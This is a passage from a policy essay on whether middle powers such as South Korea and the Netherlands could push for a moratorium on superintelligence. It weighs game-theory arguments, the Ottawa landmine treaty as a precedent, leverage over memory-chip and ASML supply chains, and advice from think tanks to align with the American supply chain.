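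SMIC's example is also weaker than Amir suggests. It shows that a determined state can get around controls its rivals impose. A state that agreed to a pause because it feared losing control of its own AI systems would have less reason to cheat, though a government that doubted the danger might still cheat.

### Why a pause might suit the followers

The usual objection to a pause is that each state does better by racing, whatever the others do. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, disputes this, drawing on a 2026 game theory paper by Roussel, Anthony Aguirre and colleagues. It argues that a superintelligence out of control would threaten its maker as well as its rivals, whereas a nuclear weapon mainly threatens the enemy. If a state thinks losing control would be bad enough compared with the gains from winning the race, a moratorium serves its own interest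 better than racing.

A much simpler calculation than the one in the paper illustrates the idea. If winning safely has a value of 1 and losing control does harm C on the same scale, a state with a chance w of winning, in a race with a chance p of ending in loss of control, can expect roughly w − pC. With an even chance of winning and a one-in-ten chance of losing control, the expected value of racing is negative once C is above 5.

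The essay is about states in the race, but the calculation is more revealing for states outside it. France and South Korea have almost no chance of winning outright. As customers, they might get a tenth of the winner's benefit while facing almost all of the danger, so the same one-in-ten risk outweighs the gain once C is above 1. These numbers are invented, and a government that put the risk at one in a thousand would reach the opposite conclusion.

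Countries behind the frontier could also lose out even if the AI race goes well. Brookings warns that those relying on American or Chinese AI may lose practical control over defence, health and industry while keeping formal sovereignty. It recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool computing power, large training runs and public purchasing, mainly in industrial AI, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars. It says there is still time to do this, but that long development times make delay especially dangerous. Brookings does not recommend a pause, but a pause at the frontier would give these countries more time, as long as it exempted their own smaller projects.

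That benefit could also wreck an agreement, because the leaders would notice that the pause was helping their competitors. Washington would particularly mind if it helped China, whose companies are closest behind.

### A treaty without the superpowers

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member of the British House of Lords and former minister who does not speak for the government, thinks Britain should lead the way to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published during the New Delhi summit, he cited Britain's part in earlier treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of the world's states have ratified, and the Ottawa Treaty against landmines.

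The Ottawa Treaty on landmines is the better precedent for middle powers. Canada convened the talks, and more than 120 states signed in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Many signatories stopped making and selling mines, and even some countries that did not sign cut back. But Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the Call for Control, announced in 2025 that they were leaving the mine treaty because Russia had never joined it and had attacked Ukraine. Frontier AI also differs from mines, which dozens of countries once made. If only states without frontier companies agreed not to build superintelligence, they would be promising not to do something they were not doing.

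Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and two colleagues tried to solve that problem in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members of their proposed agreement would renounce superintelligence, let one another verify compliance, and put growing trade pressure on states that did not join. No government has publicly taken up the plan.

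Its force would depend on the parts of the chip supply chain that middle powers control. These include ASML's chip-printing machines and the optics that Zeiss in Germany makes for them. Japanese companies supply much of the special chemicals and wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make roughly four fifths of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in almost every leading AI chip and that the processor needs for training.

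A South Korean ban on memory exports would take effect first. Micron, an American company, and other suppliers could at first provide enough memory for perhaps a fifth of the AI chips that the world now makes. A Dutch embargo on ASML's machines would work more slowly, because chipmakers already own many of them, although these would gradually fail without ASML's engineers and spare parts. Neither measure would affect chips already in data centres. OpenAI could continue to train on those for years, so the middle powers could slow the growth of computing power but could not impose a pause.

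South Korea would also suffer heavily, since memory chips are one of its main exports and about 28,500 American soldiers help defend it. Brookings argues against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation that middle powers most need to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint.

### The advice to join the American supply chain

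Chatham House says middle powers can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share costs with one another, or hedge between suppliers. It advises countries that specialise to exchange what they make for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise wants contracts and technical arrangements that secure access to imported AI, and suggests that each country find a bottleneck in the AI economy that it can occupy.

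This is close to what South Korea, the UAE and India were already doing in 2026, and it competes with a pause for the same resources. A government that trades memory or power for access to the next model benefits from that model's release. If it threatened to cut off the memory to stop the model, it would probably lose its access. The June directive showed how weak such a bargain can be. Chatham House openly accepts this risk, calling alignment a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access.

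Amir argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause but can convene rivals and draft standards that neither Washington nor Beijing could propose to the other without appearing to give way. He would start with two rules that help a state even if its enemy ignores them, one requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force and the other requiring direct lines between the major powers for AI emergencies. Neither would limit how a company trains a model. Governments that wanted to restrain training could use the same method to draft capability thresholds, inspection procedures and a fair ceiling on computing power before anyone needed them. This would cost them far less than an embargo on memory chips.
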